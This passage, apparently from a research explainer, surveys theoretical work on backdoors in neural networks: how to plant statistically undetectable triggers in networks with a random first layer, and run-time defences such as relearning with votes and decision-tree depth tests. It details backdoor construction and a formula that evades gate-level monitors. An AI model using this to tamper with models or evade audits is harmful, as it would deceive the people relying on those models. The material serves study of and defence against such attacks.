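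The third remedy is for several servers to generate the coins jointly, using a protocol like the one Manuel Blum described in 1981 for tossing a coin by telephone. Each server chooses a number between 0 and 1 and publishes a commitment to it, which hides the number but prevents the server from changing it later. Once every server has committed, they reveal their numbers, add them and keep the fractional part of the sum. If one server chose 0.37 and another 0.90, the result is 0.27. As long as one server chooses uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random even if Snoogle runs one of the others, because every server had to commit before seeing the other numbers.

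All of this assumes that the bank and Snoogle have agreed which numbers should be random and what distribution they should come from. That is plausible when the bank knows the method it wants and is only renting computers. If the bank hired Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle also chooses the method. It could propose a network whose first layer has particular values, claim that these work better than random ones, and then prove truthfully that it used them. The bank could not treat this as a sign of bad faith, because developers often have good reasons to start from weights that someone else has trained. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this situation considerably harder and leave it to future work.

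## Deep networks whose tampered and honest versions are almost identically distributed

A defender with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoor in the cosine network by searching for a vector like s. Honestly drawn weights almost never have one, so finding one would prove tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor that also depends on a secret vector, but honest networks of the same kind contain vectors just like it, so finding one proves almost nothing. Their construction also works for deep networks, whereas the cosine network has only one hidden layer.

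### Distant inputs, nearly equal outputs

With this backdoor, Snoogle can change the input a lot while the output stays almost the same, whereas the backdoors described so far turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output. The original and changed inputs together are called an invariance-based adversarial example. Formally, two different inputs x and x′ are δ-colliding for a model M if ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length.

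This wouldn't help a customer whose loan the bank has refused, because the doctored application would also be refused. It is more useful against a model that compares records. Suppose the bank buys a model that turns each customer's transaction record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats records with close embeddings as similar. Snoogle could then alter every entry in a trusted customer's record, and the bank's system would still match the altered record to that customer.

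### Three constraints on the network

The theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The later layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that together they stretch every distance by a factor between some c > 0 and some C. The ratio β = C/c is their distortion.
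- The inputs are lists of n whole numbers from a bounded range, like pixel values from 0 to 255.

Multiplying by a random matrix with few rows is a standard way to compress data. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, this approximately preserves the distances within a given collection of points. The lemma does not cover every possible pair of points, and the backdoor uses pairs whose distances are not preserved.

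The constraint on the later layers ensures that all exceptions come from the first layer, where the cryptographic argument applies. If two inputs have nearly equal final outputs, their first-layer outputs must be nearly equal too. Ordinary ReLU units violate this constraint because they turn all negative numbers into 0, but leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01, satisfy it.

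Whole-number inputs make collisions hard to find. If inputs could be arbitrary real numbers, anyone could use elimination to solve the m equations Av = 0 for the n unknown entries of a nonzero v, then add v to any input without changing the output. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a nonzero v that even nearly satisfies these equations when its entries must be small whole numbers.

### A matrix drawn to fit a vector

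Snoogle first picks a secret vector z at random from the 2ⁿ vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. It then draws each row a of the matrix from the normal distribution, restricted to rows that satisfy

|⟨a, z⟩| ≤ κ√n,

where κ is a tiny tolerance. To make a trigger, it adds z to the input. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the first layer's output barely changes, and the later layers can enlarge the difference by at most the factor C.

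The vector z divides the columns of the matrix into two groups, and in each row the two groups must have almost equal sums. For the row (0.9, 0.3, −0.5, −1.1), the vector (1, −1, −1, 1) works, because 0.9 − 1.1 and 0.3 − 0.5 are both −0.2. If the matrix has 20 rows, the same division must balance all 20.

With n = 1000 and m = 20, setting κ to 2 · 2^(−n/m) gives 2⁻⁴⁹. In an honest row, ⟨a, z⟩ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √1000, or about 32. Snoogle needs it to be within 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ of zero. Drawing honest rows until one fit would take about 700 trillion attempts per row. Snoogle can instead choose the value of ⟨a, z⟩ first and then draw the row from the normal vectors that have this product with z, which is quick.

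### Counting the balancing vectors

It is tempting to think that A has exactly the honest distribution, because z was random and the rows are normal apart from one condition. This is slightly wrong. Let N(A) be the number of ±1 vectors that balance every row of A to within the tolerance. Snoogle's procedure can arrive at A from any of these N(A) vectors, so it favours matrices that have many of them. If ρ₀ is the honest probability density and ρ₁ is Snoogle's, then

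ρ₁(A) = ρ₀(A) · N(A) / E[N],

where E[N] is the average of N over honest matrices.

If every matrix A had the same number of balancing vectors, N(A), the two distributions would be identical. Some cryptographic functions have this property because they use arithmetic in finite groups and every instance has the same symmetry. A matrix of real numbers has no such symmetry, so Bogdanov and his co-authors had to work out how much N(A) varies.

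A given ±1 vector balances one honest row with probability q ≈ 0.8κ, so the average number of vectors that balance all m rows is E[N] = 2ⁿqᵐ. In the example, this is about 11,000 out of roughly 10³⁰¹ candidates.

The variation depends on pairs of ±1 vectors y and z. Let r = ⟨y, z⟩/n. If r = 0, whether A balances y is independent of whether it balances z. Otherwise, the probability that A balances both can exceed the product of the separate probabilities, by a factor of at most (1 − r²)^(−m/2). For two random vectors, r² averages 1/n, so the factor is typically about 1 + m/(2n), or 1.01 in the example. Nearly identical pairs have much larger factors but are too rare to matter. Most of the variation comes from nearly perpendicular pairs, each of which contributes very little.

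In the example, then, the standard deviation of N(A) is only about 10% of its mean. By the formula for ρ₁, the total variation distance between honest and tampered matrices is half the average of |N(A)/E[N] − 1|, so it must be small as well. The general bound in the theorem is

total variation distance ≲ √(m/n),

up to logarithmic factors, and it tends to zero if m grows with n but more slowly.

For n = 1000 and m = 20, √(m/n) is about 0.14. A distance of 0.14 is far from negligible, since it would let a test guess right 57% of the time. But this figure ignores constants, and with a standard deviation of 10%, the distance in this example is at most about 0.05.

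No better analysis could show that the distance is negligible, because a simple test already achieves an advantage of order √(m/n). The bank adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. For an honest matrix, this total averages 20,000, with a standard deviation of 200. Each of Snoogle's rows has almost no component along z, which lowers the average total by 1 per row, to 19,980. If the bank suspects tampering whenever the total is below 19,990, it will be right about 52% of the time, and it could hardly do better even with unlimited computing time.

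The guarantee covers only a single model, and small advantages add up over many. If the bank had 400 models with separately drawn matrices, either all honest or all tampered, the totals for the two cases would differ by 8,000 with a standard deviation of about 4,000, so the bank would usually guess correctly which case it faced.

### What the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor can still be useless if people without the key can do the same things as its owner. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest output distance ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ that any efficient algorithm can achieve without the key, for two different inputs of its choice. The denominator is the largest output distance between x and x + z, over all inputs x. At a strength of 1, the key gives no advantage. Above 1, the owner can start from any input and produce a closer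 collision than others can find even for a single pair of their choice.

For their construction they prove that the strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

again up to constants and smaller factors. With n = 1000 and m = 20 this is 2⁵⁰/(141β), or about 8 × 10¹²/β. Compressing the input more strongly helps Snoogle twice, because a smaller m/n makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

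The distortion β can greatly reduce the guaranteed strength. A leaky ReLU with the common factor of 0.01 can contribute a distortion of 100 in every layer. At these sizes, six layers would reduce the guaranteed strength to about 8 and seven to below 1, even if the weight matrices caused no distortion. This is a worst-case bound, so the real strength could be much higher. Larger networks can be deeper and still have a strong guarantee. If m is √n and the depth is the fourth root of n, the guaranteed strength grows exponentially in m.

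The bound assumes that nobody can efficiently find a good balancing vector for an honest matrix. Such vectors exist for κ as small as about 2^(−n/m), but the best known polynomial-time algorithm only reaches κ of order √(m/n). In the example, these values are about 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.14. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025) provides evidence for a real gap between what exists and what can be found efficiently, by proving that balancing vectors are hard to find if standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case. A collision between two inputs can involve larger whole numbers than ±1, and *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) extends the hardness result to them. Bogdanov and colleagues can therefore base their theorem on Learning With Errors, which also underlies the cosine backdoor's assumption.

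If an efficient algorithm finds two different inputs x and x′ with nearly equal outputs, then Ax and Ax′ must also be nearly equal, because the later layers cannot shrink distances by much. The algorithm has then found a nonzero vector of small integers, x − x′, that A maps close to zero, which no efficient algorithm can do under the assumption.

This argument has a gap, because the assumption is about honest matrices and the algorithm attacks a tampered one. A total variation distance of 0.05 would allow the algorithm to succeed on up to 5% of tampered matrices while always failing on honest ones. The proof closes the gap with the Rényi divergence, another measure of distance, which is the logarithm of the ratio E[N²]/E[N]². If an algorithm succeeds on tampered matrices with probability p, it must succeed on honest ones with probability at least p² divided by that ratio. The ratio is about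 1.01 here, so an algorithm that works on one tampered matrix in a hundred would also work on at least about one honest matrix in ten thousand, which the assumption rules out.

The 2022 lattice-based backdoor has a strength below 1 by this measure. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. In the cosine network, the strongest adversarial example is the smallest change that flips the answer, and the key does not provide that change.

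A likely reason is that the cosines are so sensitive. If the bank moves an input a distance of 1 in a random direction, the phase of each hidden unit changes by roughly a full turn, and the amount differs from unit to unit. This scrambles the features, so the new answer has roughly an even chance of being the opposite of the old one. Snoogle's key, which had length 20, works reliably, but with a few random attempts anyone could find a shorter shift that also works. The customer could therefore flip the answer without paying Snoogle.

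### What an unlimited search would find

Suppose the bank has unlimited computing time and tries all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ vectors on its 20-row matrix. If the matrix is honest, the bank will find about 11,000 vectors that balance every row. If Snoogle tampered with it, the bank will find about 1% more on average, which is far less than the normal variation between honest matrices. Snoogle's z will be on the bank's list, but the bank can't identify it because, given the matrix, each vector on the list is equally likely to be the one Snoogle started from.

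In the 2022 construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, honest weights lack the hidden direction, so a faster algorithm or other mathematical advance could one day expose it. Such an advance would do little to expose the newer backdoor, because although the bank might then find balancing vectors, it would find them in honest models too. The advance would make the key worthless, however, since everyone could then make collisions.

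So the honest and tampered networks differ mainly in whether somebody knows one of the vectors. That depends on how the matrix was generated, and the weights contain almost no trace of the difference.

A training record would not add to that trace, because Snoogle departs from the honest procedure only in how it draws A. As with the cosine network, the bank would have to control the source of the randomness.

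The key is much better evidence than the weights. Anyone who presents a good balancing vector for the bank's model probably drew the matrix or got the vector from whoever did, since nobody could have computed it after the matrix was drawn. Bogdanov et al. suggest using this to prove who trained a model. The verifier runs the model on the vector z and on the all-zero input, and checks that the outputs are nearly equal. Once z is public, anybody can repeat the proof, so they propose combining it with zero-knowledge proofs, which would convince the verifier without revealing z. An innocent trainer has no similar way to show that he does not know such a vector.

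The theorem also implies that every honest network of this kind has collisions, meaning pairs of very different inputs with nearly equal outputs. Any certificate that such a network has no collisions would therefore be false, but no efficient algorithm can find one of these pairs if the lattice assumptions hold. Designers of cryptographic functions usually have to build in such hardness deliberately, with rigid arithmetic in finite structures where a small change can ruin the security. Here the hardness comes from an ordinary data-compression step, and training the later layers does not remove it.

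### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor's strength on a single layer with 100 columns. They compared the length of Az for the planted vector with the shortest length three algorithms could reach using only the entries −1, 0 and 1. The first algorithm picks the shortest column of the matrix. The second finds an exact real-valued solution and rounds its entries to +1 or −1. The second and third both come from the earlier work on whole-number collisions, and each had 100 attempts. With 10 rows, the planted vector gave a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the best algorithm reached 0.03. With 30 rows, the figures were 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.13. They put the strength at roughly 10⁹, though the ratios of the best algorithm's length to the planted vector's are a little lower, between about 2 × 10⁸ and 4 × 10⁸.

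They also tried LLL, the standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, on matrices with up to 50 columns and three rows for every ten columns. It failed to find the planted vector whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3). They expect rounding errors to make LLL fail beyond 50 columns, whatever the value of κ. But LLL can also run in exact arithmetic, so it is unclear how much protection rounding errors provide.

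These experiments do not illustrate the statistical guarantee, because an unlimited search would expose the planted vectors. An honest matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns typically has balancing vectors only down to a κ of about 2⁻¹⁰, or one thousandth, and the planted vectors had a κ millions of times smaller. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it plausible that no efficient test could distinguish the planted matrices from honest ones, but they have not proved it. Their one statistical check, a standard test of whether each row looks normally distributed, found nothing unusual. This is weak evidence, because the test examines rows one at a time and the planted pattern is a direction common to all of them.

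In another experiment, they trained a complete network on Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The network turns each 784-pixel picture into an embedding, starting with a frozen matrix of 256 rows. A penalty during training kept the later layers close to distance-preserving. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints still allow some useful learning. Adding a multiple of z can push black or white pixels out of the permitted range, so they made the test pictures greyer, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their demonstration, the embeddings of an ankle boot picture and its visibly altered version were much closer together than those of two ordinary ankle boot pictures.

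The theorem is of little use for this network because the matrix is too close to square. With n = 784 and m = 256, √(m/n) is 0.57 and the bound on the strength is about 0.02/β. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact statistical distance for particular sizes to future work.

### Networks trained end to end

Most networks do not meet all three constraints, but for the tampering to be undetectable, the first layer only has to start as a random normal matrix. The later layers could contain ordinary ReLUs or end in a ten-way classifier, and training could even change the first layer. The tampered and honest models would remain just as close in distribution, because training would process both in the same way. The other constraints are needed to keep the key useful and to stop other people from matching it.

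Training that changes the first layer worsens the balance. Suppose it moves every weight in the 20-row example by a millionth, in directions unrelated to z. Then ⟨a, z⟩ grows from below 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is still tiny compared with 32 for an honest row, so the key would keep much of its usefulness. If the weights moved by a tenth, the product would be about 3, hardly better than known algorithms achieve. Storing the weights with less precision has a similar effect. Snoogle needs about 50 binary digits per weight, and rounding to the common 32-bit format would leave imbalances of around a millionth.

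The constraint on the later layers excludes classifiers, including the bank's loan model. A network that outputs only ten numbers, or one, has to discard information somewhere after the first layer, and the layer that does so maps some distant points to the same output. The key would still work on such a network, since adding z leaves the output almost unchanged. But people without the key could probably find collisions too, by exploiting that later layer. This is why Bogdanov and colleagues chose an embedding model for their demonstration.

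Whole-number inputs are a mild restriction for images. They are less natural for language models, even though text is made of discrete symbols. A language model usually begins by looking up a learned vector for each word or word fragment, so adding 1 to a word's number in the vocabulary would replace it with an unrelated word.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues), both from May 2026, target standard image classifiers. Their guarantees are computational or conjectural rather than statistical. Eggen and colleagues concede that a full proof would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has.

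This description is needed because the definition of undetectability compares tampered models with honestly trained ones. For a frozen normal matrix, ρ₀ is a textbook formula, so Bogdanov and his co-authors could calculate exactly how Snoogle's procedure distorts it. Trained weight matrices look quite unlike random ones, because training creates a few dominant directions and correlations between weights, and their distribution has no known formula. Choudhary and colleagues face the same difficulty, and their proof compares the tampered model with a slightly randomised copy of one trained model instead of with the whole range of models that honest training might have produced.

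The missing theory is also a problem for defenders. A bank that finds an unusually strong direction in a trained layer has no formula for how likely honest training is to produce one. It could train many honest models and compare, but it hired Snoogle because it lacked the money and expertise to train models itself.

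## Catching a trigger at run time when the model is simple enough

Once somebody submits a trigger, the bank can examine it together with the model, which it could not do when the model arrived. How much this helps depends mainly on how complicated the model is.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that averaging a model's outputs over random noise added to the input works as a run-time defence if the true answers vary smoothly and the trigger changes the input by less than the noise does. Christiano and colleagues drop the smoothness assumption. They define a game between an attacker and a defender, and ask for which classes of functions the defender can win.

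### The rules of the game

The game is about a class F of functions that read a string of n bits and output 0 or 1. F might contain all decision trees up to a certain size, for example. A round goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\*, a random draw from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and picks a backdoored function f\* from F. It must give a different answer on the trigger, so f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*), but a random input from D may expose a difference between f and f\* with probability at most ε.
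4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f with a fresh random input x, or f\* with the trigger x\*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. She wins if she accepts the honest pair or rejects the backdoored one.

If the attacker breaks the rule in step 3, the defender wins whenever the coin gives her the backdoored pair. Guessing wins half the time, and the class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

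The defender can read the full description of the function she receives. She can also draw as many random inputs from D as she likes and run the function on them. She has no training data with trustworthy labels, and when she holds f\*, she has no access to f.

In the bank example, Snoogle trains an honest model. A random customer then offers a bribe, and Snoogle alters the model so that it gets this customer's application wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues, in their paper on oblivious defence, give a similar example in which a developer hides a whitelist of favoured taxpayers in a model that screens tax returns. The game corresponds to a whitelist with one randomly chosen name. The game does not describe the profile-cleaning service, because D is unlikely ever to produce an application containing a valid signature.

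### Why chance picks the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, he would look for two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original.

Christiano and colleagues use a very simple class of functions to show that the order of the steps also matters. Each function outputs 1 on a single special string and 0 on all others. For example, the strings could be 20 bits long, which gives about a million of them, all equally likely under D.

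If the attacker could see x\* before choosing f, he would choose an f whose special string is x\* and an f\* with some other, random special string. In effect, he would be removing a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f\*. The two functions would differ on only two strings in a million. Whether the coin came up honest or backdoored, the defender would receive a function with a random special string and an unrelated random input, so she could only guess.

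Under the actual rules, the attacker has to commit to f first. The trigger x\* is then almost certainly a string on which f outputs 0, so f\* has to output 1 there. Only one function in the class does that, the one whose special string is x\*. The defender therefore sees a function that outputs 1 on the input she was given, which would happen in about one in a million honest rounds. If she rejects whenever the output is 1, she will almost never lose.

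### VC dimension

In general, a measure of complexity called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension determines the outcome of the game. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

The class of rules that approve every loan up to some limit has VC dimension 1. It shatters a set of one amount, such as 10,000, because one rule approves that loan and another refuses it. It can't shatter a set of two, because no limit allows the larger loan and forbids the smaller. If the rules can also have a lower limit, the dimension is 2. The special-string functions have dimension 1, since none of them outputs 1 on two strings. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

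Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can reach a confidence of

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

and no more. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof shows that the best possible confidence lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, as long as these are above one half.

Functions that behave like lookup tables limit how well the defender can do. Suppose the class shatters 100 inputs, meaning it contains a function for every way of labelling them. The attacker gives 99 of the inputs probability ε each and puts the remaining probability on the hundredth. He then tosses a coin for the label of each rare input. If the trigger turns out to be a rare input, he flips its label. The altered table is exactly as random as the original, so the defender can't tell from it whether a label was flipped. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the trigger is a rare input in about one round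 in a thousand, and she loses half of those rounds, so no method can bring her losses below about 0.05% of rounds.

### Relearning the model and taking a vote

The other half of the proof gives the defender a method. Let f′ be the function she holds and x′ the input. If she knew f(x′), she could compare it with f′(x′), since the two differ exactly when the round is backdoored. She doesn't have f, but f′ agrees with it almost everywhere, so she can label some random inputs with f′, learn a new function from them, and use that to predict f(x′). The prediction is likely to be right if f and f\* agree on every input she drew.

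For the learning step, Christiano and colleagues use a method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. It predicts the label of one input from m − 1 labelled ones, with an error rate of at most d/m. The method lists every labelling of all m inputs that some function in the class produces. The known labels rule out all but one or two of these. If two remain, they differ only in the missing label, and the method chooses between them by a rule fixed before it sees any labels. Haussler and his co-authors prove that some rule rejects each labelling in at most d of these choices, so the method errs for at most d of the m possible positions of the missing label. Since all m inputs are random draws, each position is equally likely, and the error rate is at most d/m.

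Suppose d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵. The defender draws 20,000 inputs, which is 1/(5ε). On average, a sample of this size contains 0.2 inputs on which f\* differs from f, so at least four samples in five contain none. The learner's error rate is at most 100/20,001, or about 0.5%. The defender repeats the procedure many times with fresh samples and rejects x′ if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′).

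The vote corrects for contaminated samples. Each sample is contaminated independently with probability at most one fifth, so with 2,000 votes the chance that a quarter or more of the samples are contaminated is at most e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000.

Adding votes may not remove the learner's own errors, because all the votes concern the same input, and the learner may get some inputs wrong every time. The proof bounds these errors with Markov's inequality, which says that a quantity that is never negative reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. On average, the learner's errors make at most 0.5% of votes wrong, so they make more than half the votes wrong for at most 1% of inputs. That bounds the losses in honest rounds. In backdoored rounds, the proof allows for a quarter of the votes being spoiled by contaminated samples, so the defender can lose if the learner's errors spoil another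 quarter. This happens for at most 2% of triggers. The coin makes the two kinds of round equally likely, so the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. In general, the bound is 3d/m plus a term for contamination that shrinks exponentially with the number of votes.

The bound for backdoored rounds depends on the trigger being chosen at random after the attacker has fixed f. Otherwise the attacker could choose as the trigger an input that the learner always gets wrong.

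Larger samples might not help. With a million inputs per vote, the learner would be more accurate on clean data, but each sample could contain about ten disagreements, and the learner might learn the backdoor too. With 1,000 inputs, nearly every sample would be clean, but the learner could be wrong on as many as 10% of inputs.

In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022), Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues had already used the same kind of vote against an attacker who corrupts a fraction η of the training examples to cause a wrong answer on one input. The lowest error a learner can guarantee against this attacker is proportional to dη, much like the dε in the game.

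These bounds are discouraging for neural networks. If a network with a million parameters has a VC dimension of about a million, a guarantee of 1.5% requires an ε of one in a billion. But ARC points out that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, which often learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires. The defence works by learning, so it would benefit from this too.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a variant that requires no learning. The defender starts with a weighting of the functions in the class and multiplies the weight of each function h by exp(−m|h − f′|), where |h − f′| is the probability that h and f′ disagree on a random input. She draws one function at random according to these weights and rejects if the drawn function disagrees with f′ on x′. Replacing f by f\* changes the chance of drawing any given function by a factor of at most exp(2mε), which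 is about 1.5 for m = 20,000 and ε = 10⁻⁵. So the function she draws depends only weakly on whether somebody tampered with f′, even if the attacker designed f\* around this input.

The guarantee for this variant is weaker by a logarithmic factor. With a suitable initial weighting, the defender's losses are of order dε log(1/(dε)). But she can check how well the variant will work in her case. If the functions she draws are usually close to f′, they would also have been close to f, because f and f′ are so similar.

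### Defence in polynomial time

Relearning by the 1994 method takes exponential time because it has to search for a suitable rule. Even without that search, 2,000 votes with 20,000 inputs each would require running the model 40 million times for every loan application.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also define a version for defenders with limited time. A class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), a method that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with confidence 1 − δ. The condition on ε is necessary because even a defender with unlimited time loses if the attacker may change too much, as the lookup tables show. An ε that is negligible in n, as in the cryptographic backdoors, meets the condition once n is large enough.

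The corresponding notion for learning is Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct", or PAC, model. A PAC learner receives an error tolerance, a failure probability, and random inputs drawn from D and labeled by an unknown function f in the class. Whatever f and D are, it must return a hypothesis that disagrees with f on at most the tolerated fraction of inputs, except with the given failure probability. The class is efficiently PAC learnable if some learner does this in time polynomial in n and in the reciprocals of the error tolerance and the failure probability.

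Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can run the fast learner in place of the slow one. To lose at most 1% of the time, she sets both the error tolerance and the failure probability to 1/1,200, so each prediction is wrong with probability at most 1/600. By the same calculation as before, these errors add at most 0.5 percentage points to her chance of losing. With 922 votes, contaminated samples add at most another 0.5 points. The learner needs only polynomially many inputs per vote, so most of the samples stay clean if ε is below one over some polynomial.

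### Easy to defend but hard to learn

The converse fails, at least if programs can query a random oracle, an imaginary public table that gives the result of an independent coin toss for every string of bits. For each n-bit key K, let f_K(x) be the table's entry for K followed by x. This gives a class of 2ⁿ functions, each easy to compute.

A learner who sees some values of f_K cannot predict the others without finding K, and she learns nothing about K from entries for other keys. She can only try keys one by one, and with n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ of them.

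The defender, however, can accept everything. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all strings, so the attacker has no f\* that agrees with f closely enough. Choosing a D that puts all its weight on a few strings where some pair of functions happens to agree doesn't help the attacker if ε is small enough. Among 2ⁿ random functions, such a set can have only about 2n strings. If D is spread evenly over them, the trigger has a probability of about 1/(2n), and if ε is smaller than that, the attacker can't change the answer even on the trigger alone.

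Accepting every input is not a very interesting defence, so Christiano and colleagues modify the class to rule it out. Each function also has one special string with its own stored answer, which overrides the table. The attacker can always make the trigger the special string and store the wrong answer for it. But the defender can read the function's description, so she only has to check whether x′ is the special string. An honest input is almost never the special string, and the class remains as hard to learn as before.

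Ordinary computers have no random oracle. The proof would still work with a random table fixed in advance, but the table would take up exponential space. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions exist, a pseudorandom function, which imitates a random table using a short key, could replace the table. The proof does not carry over directly because two keys of a pseudorandom function might give very similar functions.

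### Reading the depth of a leaf

Decision trees are a more natural example of a class where defence takes less work than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The size of the tree is its number of leaves.

If all n-bit strings are equally likely and the path to a leaf tests k different bits, a random input reaches that leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The defender runs the tree on x′ and rejects x′ if its path tests too many different bits.

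Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at a depth of 17 or more. A random input reaches any given leaf of that depth with a probability of at most 1 in 131,072. The defender would therefore reject an honest input less than 0.8% of the time, even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep.

In a backdoored round, the trigger x\* reaches one leaf in f and another in f\*. Every input that matches x\* on every bit tested on either path reaches the same two leaves, so f and f\* disagree on all of these inputs. If the leaves have depths k and k\*, these inputs make up at least 2^−(k+k\*) of all strings. The rules cap this share at ε, so with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ the two depths must add up to at least 34. But x\* is a random input, so more than 99% of the time its leaf in f is at most 16 deep. In those cases, its leaf in f\* is at least 18 deep, and the defender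 rejects.

In general, for trees with s leaves and ε below δ²/s², the defender wins with confidence 1 − δ if she rejects inputs that reach a leaf at depth log₂(s/δ) or more. She needs no random samples, and her method takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

Nobody seems to know whether a polynomial-time learner can learn small decision trees from uniformly random examples alone, but there are fast learners that choose which inputs to see labels for. The defender can run the tree to supply those labels, so relearning and voting would also work. This would be much slower than the depth test, but the depth test requires a smaller ε. With 100 input bits, a count of the possible trees shows that the VC dimension is below 10,000. Given unlimited time, relearning would therefore keep losses to 1% for an ε of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, several hundred times larger than the depth test allows.

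The depth test also relies on the bits being independent. In real loan data, income and loan size tend to rise together. A short path in f might cover applicants with low incomes, and a short path in f\* might cover applicants who want very large loans. Few applicants would follow both paths, so f and f\* could disagree about them without exceeding ε, even if both leaves were shallow. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar tests exist for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even when the inputs are not uniform, but they haven't proved this.

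### No training record needed

For relearning and voting, the bank needs to know the model's class and to have a live input and enough other applications to run through the model. It can collect those applications itself because they need no trustworthy labels, and it doesn't have to read the weights. The depth test requires reading the model but needs no inputs besides the live one. Neither method uses the training record, so a defender at deployment can win the game without it for efficiently learnable classes and for small decision trees with uniform inputs.

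A record might still reduce the remaining losses, because if the bank had an honest copy of the original lookup table, it would see at once which entry had changed. But in the game with d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵, such cases account for only about one round in a thousand.

The bank also succeeds partly because Snoogle cannot choose whose application the model gets wrong and must keep the model within the class. The second restriction already rules out some backdoors. For example, a small decision tree cannot contain a secure signature check, because anyone could trace a path back from an accepting leaf and read off a valid signature.

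A defence does not always need to assume that triggers are random. In the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues' oblivious defence, the attacker chooses the input but not the distribution or the correct answers. The defence can succeed if those answers have enough structure.

Vafa illustrates this with polynomials. Suppose the correct answer is a polynomial of degree 2 in many variables, with arithmetic modulo a large prime, and Snoogle's model is wrong on at most one input in nine. To evaluate a suspect input x\*, the bank draws a random vector b and runs the model on x\* + b, x\* + 2b and x\* + 3b. Along this line the correct answers form a quadratic p(t) in the single variable t, and every quadratic satisfies

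p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3).

If the three answers are right, they therefore give the correct value at x\*. Each of the three points by itself is uniformly random whatever x\* is, so the model is wrong on it with probability at most one ninth, and all three answers are right with probability at least two thirds. The bank can repeat the calculation and take the most common result. The bank never runs the model on x\* itself, so how Snoogle made the trigger doesn't matter.

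Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to real-valued data whose labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. Their defender only needs an answer that is accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, while Christiano's has to work out exactly what the original function would have output. Vafa lists as an open question what mathematical structure such defences need in general, and whether natural language has any of it.

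### An obstacle for Boolean formulas

The depth test runs the tree only on x′ and examines how the tree arrives at its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and would like to find more of them.

Boolean formulas are a natural class of models to try. They combine bits with AND, OR and NOT gates, and each gate's output feeds into at most one other gate. A trigger is a very unusual input, so we might expect it to give some gate a rare combination of values. The defender could then estimate how often each gate receives each combination on random inputs, and reject x′ if it gives any gate a rare one.

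Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this test. Write ab for "a and b", and a ∨ b for "a or b". With five bits, the original function is f = x₅x₄, and the backdoored formula is

f\* = (((x₁ ∨ x₅x₂)x₂ ∨ x₅x₃)x₃ ∨ x₅x₄)x₄.

Multiplying out the brackets gives x₁x₂x₃x₄ ∨ x₅x₄. This differs from f only when the first four bits are 1 and the last is 0, so the trigger is 11110.

On the trigger, every product that contains x₅ is 0, and the 1 from x₁ passes along the chain to the output. At each step an OR gate receives a 1 and a 0, and then an AND gate receives two 1s. Both combinations are common on random inputs, because when x₅ is 1 the chain often carries a 1 for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The formula extends to any number of bits, and a random input still produces each combination at each gate with probability at least one eighth. With 40 bits the trigger is one string in about a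 trillion, but every gate still receives a common combination of inputs. The 1 rarely travels the whole length of the chain while the last bit is 0, but this can't be detected by looking at any single gate.

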